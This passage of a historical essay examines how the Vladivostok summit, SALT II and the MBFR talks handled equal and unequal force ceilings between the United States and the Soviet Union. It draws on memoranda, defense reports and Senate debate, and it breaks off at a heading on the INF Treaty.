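Jackson came up before the bargaining began. On the train from the airport, Ford told Brezhnev that he would run for president in 1976 and feared that a different winner might undercut their policy. Kissinger joked that the Soviet Union was working for Jackson, because another Democrat, Walter Mondale, had withdrawn from the race after visiting Moscow. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit Memcons* (1974) also record Brezhnev saying that the talks so far had achieved no real limitation and had spurred the arms race.

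The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* is an American official's account of the main session, which ran past midnight. Ford began by saying that an agreement had to rest on equivalence and that anything else was "politically impossible in the United States". His proposal would have left the totals unequal for about six years, then equal for the last two. Brezhnev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that the American position had stiffened since October. The two sides then argued at length about which of them was enlarging its silos.

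After a break, the leaders continued with only their foreign ministers and one aide each. Brezhnev suggested 2,400 launchers for both sides if Ford gave him a letter promising not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985. The private letter would have hidden from the public that the forces would remain unequal. Kissinger called this "extremely dangerous" and warned that such a letter might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it.

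Brezhnev then asked about a difference in both launchers and MIRVs for the whole period. Kissinger replied that from a strategic standpoint he "would personally prefer it", and that he had suggested the same thing to Ford. The last 200 American launchers would be old systems of little use against the Soviet Union. Ford said he agreed on the substance, but that opponents would use an unequal agreement against him and against détente. He warned that the election might bring in an administration less committed to good relations, and added that, "without mentioning any names", Brezhnev could imagine whom he meant. After the conversation on the train, Brezhnev almost certainly understood that Ford meant Jackson.

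Gromyko objected that Ford was being one-sided. He said Soviet leaders would also face questions at home about American bases in Europe, the fleet in the Mediterranean, and British and French nuclear weapons. Ford responded by offering to give up the American submarine base at Rota, Spain, in 1984.

Brezhnev later left the room. When he returned, he proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each country, with no letter, no interim stage and a ban on new silos as the only other restriction. "Both you and we could easily explain this to our peoples," he said. His offer was more equal than the American proposal because the two countries' figures would match from the start.

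The two sides still had to decide how to count missiles carried by aircraft. Ford wanted each bomber to count as one vehicle, whatever it carried. Brezhnev asked how an aircraft with ten missiles could count as one. The next day Ford offered to count any ballistic missile with a range of over 700 kilometers toward the limit of 2,400, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session.

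The two governments recorded the terms in an *Aide-Mémoire* dated December 10, published by the Office of the Historian. A bomber would count as one vehicle if its missiles had a range of 600 kilometers or less, but each longer-range missile would count separately. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons within the totals. The new agreement would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985, and talks on possible reductions would begin no later than 1980–81. The limit of 1,320 applied to missiles, not warheads. Kissinger had told Brezhnev that it made no difference whether a MIRVed missile carried three warheads or 23.

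### What each side gave up

The Soviet Union gave up its lead of 200 launchers and, with it, the compensation it had sought for forward-based systems and allied forces. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* points out that the Soviet draft of the note said "heavy bombers" where earlier Soviet texts had said "strategic bombers". Lodal took this as confirmation that Moscow had dropped its claim about forward-based systems.

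American officials disagreed about how strong that claim was. Schlesinger had argued in October that the Soviet Union had offsetting forces, including about 600 medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Kissinger pointed out that the American systems could reach the Soviet Union, while the Soviet ones could not reach the United States. After the summit, Kissinger told the NSC that the forward-based forces could do a lot of damage in a first strike. Schlesinger interrupted: "I hope you will not use that argument publicly." The Defense Department's history records the exchange, which suggests that the Soviet complaint had more merit than American officials wanted to admit. Brezhnev dropped the complaint in return for Ford's offer on Rota, though the note of December 10 does not mention the base.

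The United States gave up its attempt to restrict heavy missiles. Its November proposal would have allowed 180 new heavy missiles, and the Soviets had about 300 silos for missiles of that size. When Kissinger asked at Vladivostok what had happened to the limit, Gromyko answered that it had been part of the arrangement that let the Soviet Union keep its 200 extra launchers, implying that the Americans could not have both equal totals and the limit. Washington also lost the lower ceiling of 1,120 on Soviet MIRVed missiles through 1983, but the proposed limits on its own B-1 bombers and Trident missiles were dropped too.

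So the agreement itself came from a trade between unlike weapons. The United States gained the right to 200 more launchers before 1984, and the Soviet Union gained the right to put MIRVs on roughly 120 more heavy missiles and on 200 more missiles overall during the same years. Ford was open about one part of the trade, asking for freedom to arm bombers as he wished in return for dropping the limit on heavy missiles. But the terms he would have to explain to Congress included none of these trades, only the same two numbers for each country.

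### How much the Jackson Amendment mattered

Ford and Kissinger's statements to Brezhnev would be weak evidence alone, because politicians often exaggerate their troubles at home to excuse refusing a concession. But the statements match what the two men had said in private. Kissinger had argued for a trade in August and October, and Ford had told his defense secretary that he could defend one in Congress. In his advice after the Moscow trip, which he did not write for Soviet readers, Kissinger gave domestic politics as the reason to insist on equality.

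Ford gives a different account in his memoir. In the extract in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs urge Ford to hold out for equal numbers but expect that he will have to compromise, while Kissinger advises him to "hang tough". The accounts are compatible if Kissinger gave this advice after Moscow, when he was pressing for equality on political grounds. The minutes taken in October 1974 are better evidence of what Kissinger preferred than a memoir published in 1979.

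This evidence shows that fear of Congress and the voters shaped the American position, but it is weaker evidence that the amendment did. Schlesinger cited the amendment on October 7, yet nobody mentioned it during the long session at Vladivostok, where Ford spoke of Congress, public opinion and the next election. Jackson would have been a problem for Ford even without the amendment, because he was a possible opponent in 1976 and the senator whose support a treaty most needed. The amendment probably added a ready-made test for a treaty. Because the Senate had already endorsed the principle, accepting lower American levels would have invited an obvious objection.

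A rival explanation is that the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting equal totals. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Nixon for them in November 1972. In May 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that equal totals "even at the 2500 level" were much better than an agreement that gave the Soviets more launchers. Schlesinger later added the argument about aim points and the worry that an unequal treaty would bind future governments.

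But the Pentagon's preference for equal totals cannot explain the result by itself. The department had wanted them throughout 1973 and 1974, and Nixon had still offered to prolong the unequal launcher numbers. The Pentagon's influence was also partly tied to Jackson's, because the senator had chosen the Chiefs' representative on the delegation and Schlesinger's case rested partly on how Congress would react. The Pentagon kept equal totals among the options, and the prospect of a Senate fight gave Ford and Kissinger a reason to adopt them, though both men considered them militarily unnecessary.

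Brezhnev had his own reasons to agree, unrelated to American law. He had told Kissinger earlier in the year that he needed the "appearance of equality", which he thought the American lead in warheads denied him. An equal ceiling on MIRVed missiles, which the Soviets could hope to reach, addressed that complaint. He also escaped the limit on heavy missiles. Still, a January 1976 briefing for Ford, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, reported his view that Moscow had conceded more than Washington by accepting equal totals that did not count forward-based systems.

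American politics therefore explains only part of the result. Ford ruled out a permanent Soviet lead, which he and Kissinger could otherwise have accepted, because he feared defeat at home. But he had been prepared to wait until 1984 for equal totals, and Brezhnev was the one who proposed making them equal from the beginning.

### Equality at the higher level

The Vladivostok ceilings required few cuts. Kissinger's October inventory of American forces adds up to 2,156 missiles and bombers, including about 250 old ones that the government was keeping only until it had an agreement. He put the Soviet force at about 2,500. The United States planned to have 1,286 missiles with MIRVs, made up of 550 land-based Minuteman, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident missiles. The Soviets had deployed no MIRVed missiles as of September 1974, but the CIA thought they could have about 1,000 by around 1980.

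| | United States | Soviet Union | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers, late 1974 | 2,156 | About 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Missiles and bombers, planned for the 1980s | 1,976 | About 2,500 | 2,400 |
| MIRVed missiles, planned or projected | 1,286 | About 1,000 | 1,320 |

The Soviet Union would have to retire about 100 launchers, and Lodal expected it to choose its oldest missiles. The United States could add 244 to its existing force, or 424 to its planned one. When Brezhnev asked how the Americans could reach the common ceiling of 2,400 without building silos, Kissinger explained that they would slow the Trident and B-1 programs and keep in service some old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines, which the United States had intended to scrap.

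An equal ceiling tends to settle near the level of the stronger side because that side must destroy weapons to lower it, while the weaker side loses nothing from a high ceiling and gains a right to build. Kissinger had predicted on October 7 that the Soviets might accept equal totals of 2,500 within a year, but that a figure close to 2,000 would take a confrontation and the threat of a massive American buildup. The final figure of 2,400 was about 70 percent of the way from the American force up to the Soviet one.

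The same thing happened with MIRVs, except that the United States had the lead. The ceiling of 1,320 was just above the total the United States planned and nearly twice the 700 that Nixon had proposed for the Soviets in June. Each country kept nearly all of its lead and gained the right to match the other's.

A trade could have produced lower numbers. The "balanced advantages" option would have allowed the two countries together 4,200 missiles and bombers and 2,400 MIRVed missiles, compared with 4,800 and 2,640 under the Vladivostok ceilings. This comparison overstates the trade's advantage, because the Soviets never agreed to stop at 2,200 missiles and bombers. Brezhnev's October offer came to 4,600 for both countries, only 200 below the final figure, and those 200 were the old American systems that Kissinger did not want.

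Ford defended the ceilings by arguing that Soviet forces would otherwise grow larger. He told the NSC on December 2 that the agreed levels were below every intelligence estimate of what Moscow might build without an agreement. Schlesinger, who had wanted limits on throw-weight, was fairly content. He said that the United States now had equal totals and could increase its own throw-weight if it needed to. He also said that the new figures were lower than those of the Interim Agreement, which was true once bombers were added to the Soviet missiles.

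Critics thought the agreement limited little because its ceiling was higher than what one side had planned. Ikle had warned before the summit that an agreement would simply reward the Soviet military if it did not change the two sides' programs. The Defense Department's historians likewise complain that the SALT ceilings allowed both sides to add delivery vehicles. President Carter shared the objection and took office in 1977 determined to get lower numbers than Ford had, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT II.

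Equal totals did not win Jackson over either. The same preface calls him "a constant thorn in the side" of the White House and the State Department, and says that critics of the talks were especially worried about the Soviet advantage in throw-weight. The Vladivostok agreement met the standard he had stated on September 7, 1972, but not the one he gave a week later, which took the size of missiles into account.

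Ford and Brezhnev had hoped to sign a treaty in 1975, but disputes over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, delayed it until 1979. Lodal had spotted the cruise missile problem within days of the summit. The Americans were developing a long-range cruise missile and expected to load 10 to 20 on each bomber, but the Soviet draft counted each missile as a delivery vehicle. Ten missiles on each of 240 planned B-1s would have filled the entire American allowance of 2,400.

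## SALT II, 1979: equal ceilings and the dispute over missile size

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It kept the equal totals agreed at Vladivostok and added tighter limits within them, with every number the same for both countries. Opponents in the United States still called the treaty unequal, mainly because Soviet missiles were bigger.

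### Four limits, one inside another

The widest limit covered heavy bombers, ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and launchers for land-based and submarine missiles. It began at 2,400 and was to fall to 2,250 during 1981. Three smaller limits applied to the more dangerous weapons within that total. The treaty documents at the American Presidency Project also include each government's count of its own forces on the day of signature.

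| Limit | What it counted | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, then 2,250 | All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Land-based MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |

One weapon could count against several limits. A MIRVed missile in a silo counted against all four. A B-52 carrying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers counted against two, and a B-52 carrying only bombs counted against one.

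This arrangement settled the argument over cruise missiles that had held up the treaty since 1974. Each bomber counted once, as Ford had wanted, but took a place that could have gone to a MIRVed missile. A country with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles could have 120 bombers armed with cruise missiles. Existing bomber types could carry no more than 20 cruise missiles each, so 120 of them could deliver 2,400.

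Soviet negotiators had refused in 1972 to state how many launchers they had, but in 1979 they signed a table that listed the numbers. Based on that table, the Soviet Union would have to dismantle 104 launchers or bombers to meet the first total and 254 to meet the second, while the United States would have to dismantle 33. The American reduction was easier than it looked, because the treaty counted mothballed aircraft and the United States had about 220 B-52s in deep storage.

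Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, presented the Soviet cut as a result of the "negotiated principle of equality". The defense analyst Edward Luttwak replied that the Soviets would be scrapping primitive missiles and bombers from the 1950s. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published both statements during the Senate debate in Jeffrey Barlow's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), a collection of quotations from supporters and opponents.

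### The heavy-missile exception

The treaty defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-19. In practice this meant the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and the United States had none.

The Soviet Union could have 308 heavy missiles and the United States none because of rules that were identical for both, not because any article of the treaty assigned those numbers. Neither country could build additional fixed launchers, convert a launcher for a light or pre-1964 missile to hold a modern heavy one, or put heavy missiles on mobile launchers. The United States had 54 large Titan II missiles, but they were of a pre-1964 type, so it could not use their silos for a new heavy missile. The Interim Agreement had contained a similar ban on conversion,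 and at Vladivostok American negotiators had given up trying to restrict heavy missiles further.

In return, the Soviet Union had dropped its claim to compensation for American aircraft based near its borders and for British and French missiles. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), counted both omissions as advantages for the United States. The exception for heavy missiles therefore had a counterpart, but it was easy to overlook because it lay outside the treaty's totals.

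The United States also lost less than it seemed by lacking the right to deploy heavy missiles. SALT II let each side deploy one new type of light land-based missile with up to ten warheads, the same maximum as the SS-18. The Pentagon planned to use this allowance for the MX and had no program for a heavy missile, so an American right to 308 heavy missiles would have been "theoretical" in the sense that Nixon and Kissinger had used in 1973. But the Jackson Amendment concerned the limits a treaty set, whether or not the United States intended to build up to them.

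### Essential equivalence

The Pentagon's own standard allowed each side to lead in some areas. Schlesinger (1974), in *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975*, told Congress that there must be "essential equivalence" between the two forces. He wrote that the United States could tolerate asymmetries as long as they did "not all favor one party", and he called this principle the essence of the SALT I agreements. Those agreements had left the Soviet Union far ahead in launchers, so his description makes sense only if American leads elsewhere, above all in warheads, made up for the difference.

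Six years later Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, stated the same idea more openly. Brown (1980) wrote in the *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1981* that the United States had to ensure that "Soviet leads or advantages in particular areas are offset by U.S. leads" in others. The administration was using this doctrine of offsetting asymmetries to judge a treaty whose published limits were equal.

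Brown added that the Soviet Union must not have a monopoly of any major military capability. Whether SALT II met that condition depends on what counts as a capability. Only the Soviets had modern heavy missiles, but the United States could also acquire the ability to destroy hardened silos by building more accurate missiles.

Neither secretary thought simple counts were a good way to predict the outcome of a war. Brown wrote that comparing inventories in isolation was "rarely illuminating" about how a battle would turn out. He also called it a myth that the Soviet buildup had greatly weakened American leverage, since responsible American leaders had never believed they could win a nuclear war with acceptable losses. Yet he wanted the two sides' forces to look equivalent as well as be equivalent, because other governments compared warheads and throw-weight and might change their behavior based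 on what they saw.

Schlesinger had explained that the United States could ignore such comparisons when it was far ahead in everything. By 1974 it led only in warheads, and Soviet officials were advertising their lead in missiles to foreign audiences. He feared that future Soviet leaders might believe their own figures and press for a diplomatic advantage in a crisis. They might realize their mistake when the United States stood firm, but by then the crisis would already have begun. He therefore wanted equivalence to be visible to the Soviet Union and to "third audiences" such as American allies.

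A weakness of this reasoning is that an observer's impression can justify almost any weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint in *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (FAS Public Interest Report, 1975). It argued that the Pentagon's "essential" equivalence had become strict equivalence wherever the United States happened to be behind, with no theory of how the gap could give the Soviets a military advantage.

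### The case against the treaty

The critics' theory was that larger missiles leave room for more warheads, so equal numbers of launchers now could mean very unequal numbers of warheads later. In his 1974 report, Schlesinger estimated that new Soviet missiles could raise the throw-weight of the land-based force from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million. With MIRVs and better accuracy, that force could have about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. Firmage and Henry calculated that, under the Vladivostok terms, the Soviet Union could replace 1,320 of its 1,410 silo-based missiles with larger ones and go from 1,410 land-based warheads to 6,700 or more.

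SALT II's limit of 820 land-based MIRVed missiles reduced this potential only slightly. The Soviets could fill it with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six.

| Land-based MIRVed missiles | Missiles | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| Soviet SS-19 | 512 | 6 | 3,072 |
| Soviet total at the limit | 820 | | 6,152 |
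| American Minuteman III, as deployed | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |

The United States had 1,054 silos. Aiming two warheads at each would take 2,108 warheads, and the SS-18s alone could carry 972 more than that. Schlesinger had warned that about 300 of these missiles could seriously threaten even strengthened American silos.

Barlow reprinted a forecast by Paul Nitze, a former member of the SALT delegation and one of the treaty's leading opponents. Nitze expected the number of Soviet warheads to double between the beginning of 1978 and the end of 1985, while the American number grew by half. He expected the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets to increase tenfold and the American ability fourfold.

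Even at the rates Nitze forecast, the United States would probably keep its lead in total warheads. Applying those rates to Brown's totals for January 1979, a year after Nitze's starting point, gives the United States about 13,800 warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union about 10,000. Nitze feared instead that the United States would lose its ability to threaten silos, which depended on the kind of warhead as well as the number.

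In 1974 Kissinger had played down extra Soviet launchers. In August 1979 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he worried about the growing vulnerability of American land-based missiles and, even more, about the growing invulnerability of Soviet ones. If the United States could no longer threaten those Soviet missiles, he said, its nuclear forces would do less to protect its allies. This concern was separate from whether the American force could survive an attack and retaliate.

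Opponents had other complaints too, among them the treaty's failure to count the Backfire bomber.

### The administration's reply

The Carter administration answered that a count of land-based warheads left out most of the American force. At the beginning of 1980 the United States had about 9,200 warheads and bombs and the Soviet Union about 6,000. Only 2,154 of the American weapons were on land-based missiles, and the other 7,000 or so were on submarines and bombers. Even if an attack destroyed every silo, the submarines at sea would have more than enough warheads to destroy Soviet cities. Some of the 7,000 would be lost too, however, because some submarines were always in port and only about 30 percent of the bombers were on high alert.

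The treaty also allowed the United States to improve those forces. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that, starting that fall, the Navy would fit existing submarines with longer-range Trident missiles, and that the first new Trident submarine would follow by mid-1981. The B-52s would receive cruise missiles. Brown told the same committee that the treaty would not force the United States to change any of these plans or those for the MX.

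On land, the United States relied on accuracy to offset the Soviet advantage in throw-weight. The chance of destroying a silo depends on each warhead's accuracy and explosive power and on how many warheads the attacker uses, so better accuracy can make up for some of the disadvantage of smaller missiles. The Pentagon planned to put a new warhead, better at destroying silos, on 300 of its Minuteman IIIs. Replacing 200 Minuteman IIIs with MX missiles would add as many as 1,400 warheads, or seven per missile.

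The most direct reply was that SALT II limited the number of warheads per missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. The SS-18 was therefore limited to ten, even if it could lift more. Another rule stopped the Soviets from preparing to evade this limit by testing lighter warheads on the same missile. Suppose an SS-18 could carry 20 smaller warheads. The 308 heavy missiles could then carry 6,160 warheads without the treaty but only 3,080 with it.

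This answer was good only until the end of 1985, when the treaty and its limit on warheads would expire but the large missiles would still be in their silos. Jackson had made a similar argument about the American lead in warheads in 1972, and he had been partly right. In mid-1974 the United States had 7,940 warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,600, or about three to one. By January 1980 its lead had fallen to about three to two, even though it had added more than 1,200 warheads.

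The two sides also disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would have without a treaty. George Seignious, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that they could have more than 1,100 land-based MIRVed missiles by 1985. John Lehman, a former deputy director of the same agency, thought they would probably not exceed 900. At six warheads per missile, the treaty's limit of 820 missiles would prevent at least 1,680 warheads if Seignious was right, but no more than 480 if Lehman was. The treaty's value as a restraint on throw-weight therefore depended heavily on forecasts that neither man could prove.

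### From launchers to throw-weight

In 1972, critics in Washington had mainly cited the Soviet lead of 648 missile launchers. SALT II made the launcher totals equal, so the critics turned to throw-weight, which was still unequal, and the warheads it might allow.

Jackson had already raised the issue of missile size in 1972, but he could make his case without it then because the launcher numbers were also unequal. By 1979 he needed it, since SALT II set equal ceilings. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk that Jackson gave potential Soviet advantages in land-based missiles far more weight than American advantages in submarines and bombers. Anyone who weighs the two forces this way will find an inequality in almost any treaty that equalizes only the totals.

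The administration instead emphasized total warheads, submarines and bombers, where the United States was ahead. Few Americans on either side of the debate argued that equality required giving up the American lead of more than 3,000 warheads. This fits the scientists' 1975 complaint that people demanded equality mostly where their own country was behind.

The dispute was about more than which numbers suited each side. Some inequalities matter more than others because a country can turn them into something more dangerous. The Soviet Union could turn spare throw-weight into warheads, and had already done so on a large scale, whereas the American lead in old B-52s in storage was of little use. SALT II left the missiles unequal but dealt with this problem by limiting how many warheads each could carry.

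An equal limit on throw-weight would have met the objection more fully, but it would have required the Soviet Union to rebuild its land-based force, as Kissinger had pointed out in 1974. Moscow would probably have asked for equality in cruise missiles or bases in return. The negotiators could equalize launchers because the two totals were already close. The remaining differences attracted attention and were harder to settle because one side was far ahead and did not want to give up its lead.

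### Why the Senate never voted

Whether SALT II met the Jackson Amendment depended on which of Jackson's statements a senator applied. Its shared ceiling for missiles and bombers met the standard he had stated on September 7, 1972. But in August and again on the day of the Senate vote, he had also asked for an allowance for throw-weight, which SALT II's totals did not include. The ban on new heavy launchers gave him a second objection, because it held the United States to a lower level of that weapon than the Soviet Union. Krepon writes that Jackson found the Carter administration "woefully deficient" in meeting his standards.

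Edward Rowny, the general whom Jackson had chosen for the SALT delegation, retired from the Army and testified against the treaty that July. He said that, for the first time, the United States would be unable to maintain essential equivalence under the treaty's terms. He was opposing a treaty with equal ceilings on the basis of the Pentagon's doctrine of offsetting advantages, the same doctrine Brown used to defend it.

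The Foreign Relations Committee, which was responsible for treaties, recommended approval in November by only 9 votes to 6. On December 20 the Armed Services Committee, where Jackson was a senior member, voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report concluding that the treaty as it stood was not in the national security interest. The report could not block the treaty, but it showed how hard it would be to get the 67 votes needed if all 100 senators voted.

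The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a few days later. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate because of the invasion, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The full Senate never voted, so it never rejected the treaty over throw-weight.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan explains why Carter stopped seeking ratification when he did, but senators had voiced opposition before it happened. Throw-weight was only one source of that opposition. Critics also doubted that the United States could verify the treaty after losing its intelligence posts in Iran, and the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had increased distrust of Moscow. The treaty might have failed without the invasion, or Carter might have won over enough senators by promising more weapons. The committee votes show only that he had serious trouble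 before the end of December.

Because the treaty never entered into force, its deadlines for dismantling weapons never took effect. Each government nevertheless said it would observe the treaty's terms if the other did. President Reagan continued this policy in 1982. He later accused the Soviets of violations, and he abandoned the policy in May 1986. He said at the time that the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. He said the same of ballistic missile warheads, although SALT II had set no ceiling on total warheads.

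## Forces in Europe, 1973 to 1990: an offer to trade unlike weapons, then equal ceilings

On October 30, 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). These talks covered the armies facing each other in Central Europe and were separate from the superpowers' negotiations over intercontinental weapons. Soviet diplomats disliked the word "balanced" because it implied that the larger force should shrink more. In December 1975, NATO offered to withdraw American nuclear weapons in return for Soviet withdrawals of tanks and troops. This was a more open exchange of unlike things than the trade of launchers for MIRVs that Kissinger had favored in 1974, but the offer failed. In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that set equal ceilings on five kinds of weapon, which the Warsaw Pact had to make much larger cuts to meet.

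### Equal cuts or equal end points

The CIA (1976) counted 950,000 Pact ground troops in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and 790,000 NATO troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Pact had 18,400 tanks to NATO's 9,000. The Soviet Union could also send reinforcements overland, while the United States had to bring them across the Atlantic.

NATO relied on nuclear weapons and better aircraft to make up the difference. The United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe. According to the record of a January 1975 National Security Council meeting, filed with Kissinger's briefing paper, Ford said that the Pact's two-to-one lead in aircraft "looks awesome". Schlesinger replied that American planes were far better and that 1,500 more could arrive quickly. But Soviet tanks were about as good as American ones, and the United States could not quickly send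 more of its own.

NATO wanted each side to end up with about 700,000 ground troops. The Pact wanted equal cuts of 20,000 troops each, followed by 5 percent and then 10 percent. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady 1981) puts the total cut at about 17 percent. The two proposals lead to different results when applied to the figures NATO presented in November 1973.

| Ground troops | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Pact lead |
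|---|---|---|---|
| Western figures, 1973 | 925,000 | 777,000 | 148,000 |
| After a 17 percent cut by each side | 768,000 | 645,000 | 123,000 |
| After cuts to a common ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 | None |

The common ceiling would require the Pact to withdraw 225,000 troops and NATO 77,000, a ratio of nearly three to one. Equal percentage cuts would preserve most of the Pact's lead and formalize it in a treaty. Pact negotiators replied that the two sides were already equal and that NATO was therefore seeking an advantage by asking for unequal cuts.

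NATO divided its plan into two phases. In the first, the United States would withdraw 29,000 troops and the Soviet Union a tank army of 68,000 troops and 1,700 tanks. Kissinger thought Moscow would not accept this, and told Ford that "No Soviet leader can go to the Politburo" and defend such an exchange. He also thought that the Vladivostok agreement was a good argument for equality in the Vienna talks, and that the imbalance in Europe would matter more once the two sides had equal strategic forces.

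### The Option III offer

Option III, named for its place in a list of American proposals from 1973, also offered the Soviet Union the withdrawal of 1,000 American nuclear warheads, 54 nuclear-capable F-4 aircraft and 36 Pershing ballistic missile launchers. American officials had held the offer back partly because these were forward-based systems, which the Soviets were trying to include in SALT. After Brezhnev dropped that demand at Vladivostok, the United States could offer to withdraw them in the Vienna talks.

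In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's successor as national security adviser, described the package as a "make-weight" for the larger Soviet cuts. NATO still wanted to end with equal troop numbers and was offering nuclear reductions in exchange. It did not seek equality in tanks. Subtracting 1,700 from the CIA's figure would have left the Pact with 16,700 tanks against NATO's 9,000.

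The nuclear package had to compensate the Soviet Union for withdrawing the tanks and 39,000 more troops than the United States would. There was no accepted rate for exchanging nuclear weapons for troops and tanks. The United States was offering about a seventh of its warheads in Europe for about a tenth of the Pact's tanks in the area, which looked fairly even as shares of the totals. But American officials thought they had more warheads than they needed. At the January 1975 meeting, General Brown said that the Joint Chiefs were willing to remove 1,600 and called the basis for the existing requirement "indefensible". Schlesinger expected Congress to press for cuts anyway, and noted that the warheads could return rapidly in an emergency.

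This made the trade attractive to Washington, which would give up weapons it valued little in exchange for the removal of tanks it feared. The same facts gave Moscow reason to think the offer was too small. The Soviets could also have returned their tank army in a crisis, though moving 1,700 tanks would have been slower and easier to see.

### Why the offer lapsed

In Moscow in January 1976, Brezhnev told Kissinger that he welcomed the inclusion of nuclear weapons but objected that the offer depended on accepting NATO's whole plan, according to the Office of the Historian's record. He proposed that American and Soviet forces be cut first, each by 2 or 3 percent of its own alliance's total. Kissinger doubted that the West would accept this rapidly, and Gromyko replied that it could accept slowly.

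The formal Soviet proposal in February borrowed from Option III but made the withdrawals equal. Each superpower would remove 300 tanks, 54 nuclear-capable aircraft, 36 air defense missile launchers and an unspecified number of ballistic missile launchers. Scowcroft warned Ford that this would "strip Option III of its value". If both countries withdrew 54 aircraft, the United States could no longer trade its aircraft for a larger Soviet withdrawal of tanks.

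NATO's members had their own doubts, because any withdrawal would also set a ceiling on what remained. In October 1975, American officials debated whether to seek limits on Soviet nuclear weapons too, which would probably mean accepting limits on American tanks. Britain would agree to leave Soviet nuclear weapons unlimited only if Washington promised not to propose limits on allied systems later. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the State Department warned his colleagues that they could not "sell the same horse twice", according to the Office of the Historian. If NATO had already traded Option III for the tank army's withdrawal, it could not use the ceilings that came with it to gain another concession. West Germany strongly opposed separate national ceilings, which would have restricted its army.

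The offer also interfered with American military planning. The Pentagon intended to replace many F-4s with newer aircraft that were not equipped to carry nuclear weapons. In another memorandum to Ford, Scowcroft wrote that this would have reduced the number of American nuclear-capable aircraft in the area under negotiation from 192 in 1976 to 48 in 1980. Washington would have removed 144 without getting anything in return, while asking Moscow for concessions in return for removing 54. The Pentagon changed its plans to avoid this.

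In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe and to withdraw 1,000 American warheads, the number in Option III, without waiting for a Soviet concession (NATO, 1979). That month, it also made a simpler MBFR proposal that postponed all discussion of armaments. Moscow had kept its tank army and the warheads would be withdrawn anyway, but it now faced the new missiles.

Option III is only limited evidence against trading unlike weapons. Moscow rejected the troop cuts that NATO attached to the offer, so the talks might have failed even if the two sides had agreed on how many tanks a warhead was worth.

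### The dispute over troop numbers

In June 1978 the Pact accepted NATO's goal of 700,000 ground troops on each side, which had been the main issue in dispute. By then, however, the two alliances also disagreed about how many troops the Pact already had. The Pact had reported 805,000 for January 1976. NATO's estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher, according to Brady.

The Pact needed to withdraw 105,000 troops to reach the ceiling by its own figure, but at least 255,000 by NATO's. If NATO's figure was right but NATO had accepted the Pact's, the Pact would still have had about 850,000 troops after removing 105,000, while the treaty would have recorded 700,000 on each side. The Pact's concession in 1978 was therefore much smaller than it seemed, because it came with the condition that NATO accept the Pact's data.

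NATO's figures were uncertain too. The paper Hill forwarded in *MBFR Options* (1983) explains that American intelligence could not count soldiers directly, so analysts identified military units and estimated how many people were in each. They were confident they could detect changes in the structure of the Pact's forces large enough to threaten NATO, but not a violation of up to several tens of thousands of troops. Support units were especially hard to estimate. In 1975, Schlesinger had told Ford that the American estimate had risen by 70,000 in a year. He preferred to seek the removal of a tank army because the United States could verify it.

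Each revision of the troop estimates changed the size of the cuts. Early in 1975, Kissinger said that the second phase would require the Pact to withdraw 157,000 troops. A year later, Scowcroft put the number at about 180,000. It had risen because NATO raised its estimate of the Pact's forces while keeping the same ceiling. Since a higher estimate meant a larger Pact withdrawal, each side had a reason to distrust the other's figures.

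To get around the problem, American officials in 1983 considered having the two alliances sign a treaty first, inspect each other's forces, and make cuts only after agreeing on the numbers. The options paper predicted that the Pact would immediately dismiss this as an intrusive attempt to prove NATO's figures. In March 1988, a British defense minister was still blaming slow progress on the East's refusal to provide information about its forces, according to the record of the British Parliament (Hansard, 1988). The MBFR talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

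### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

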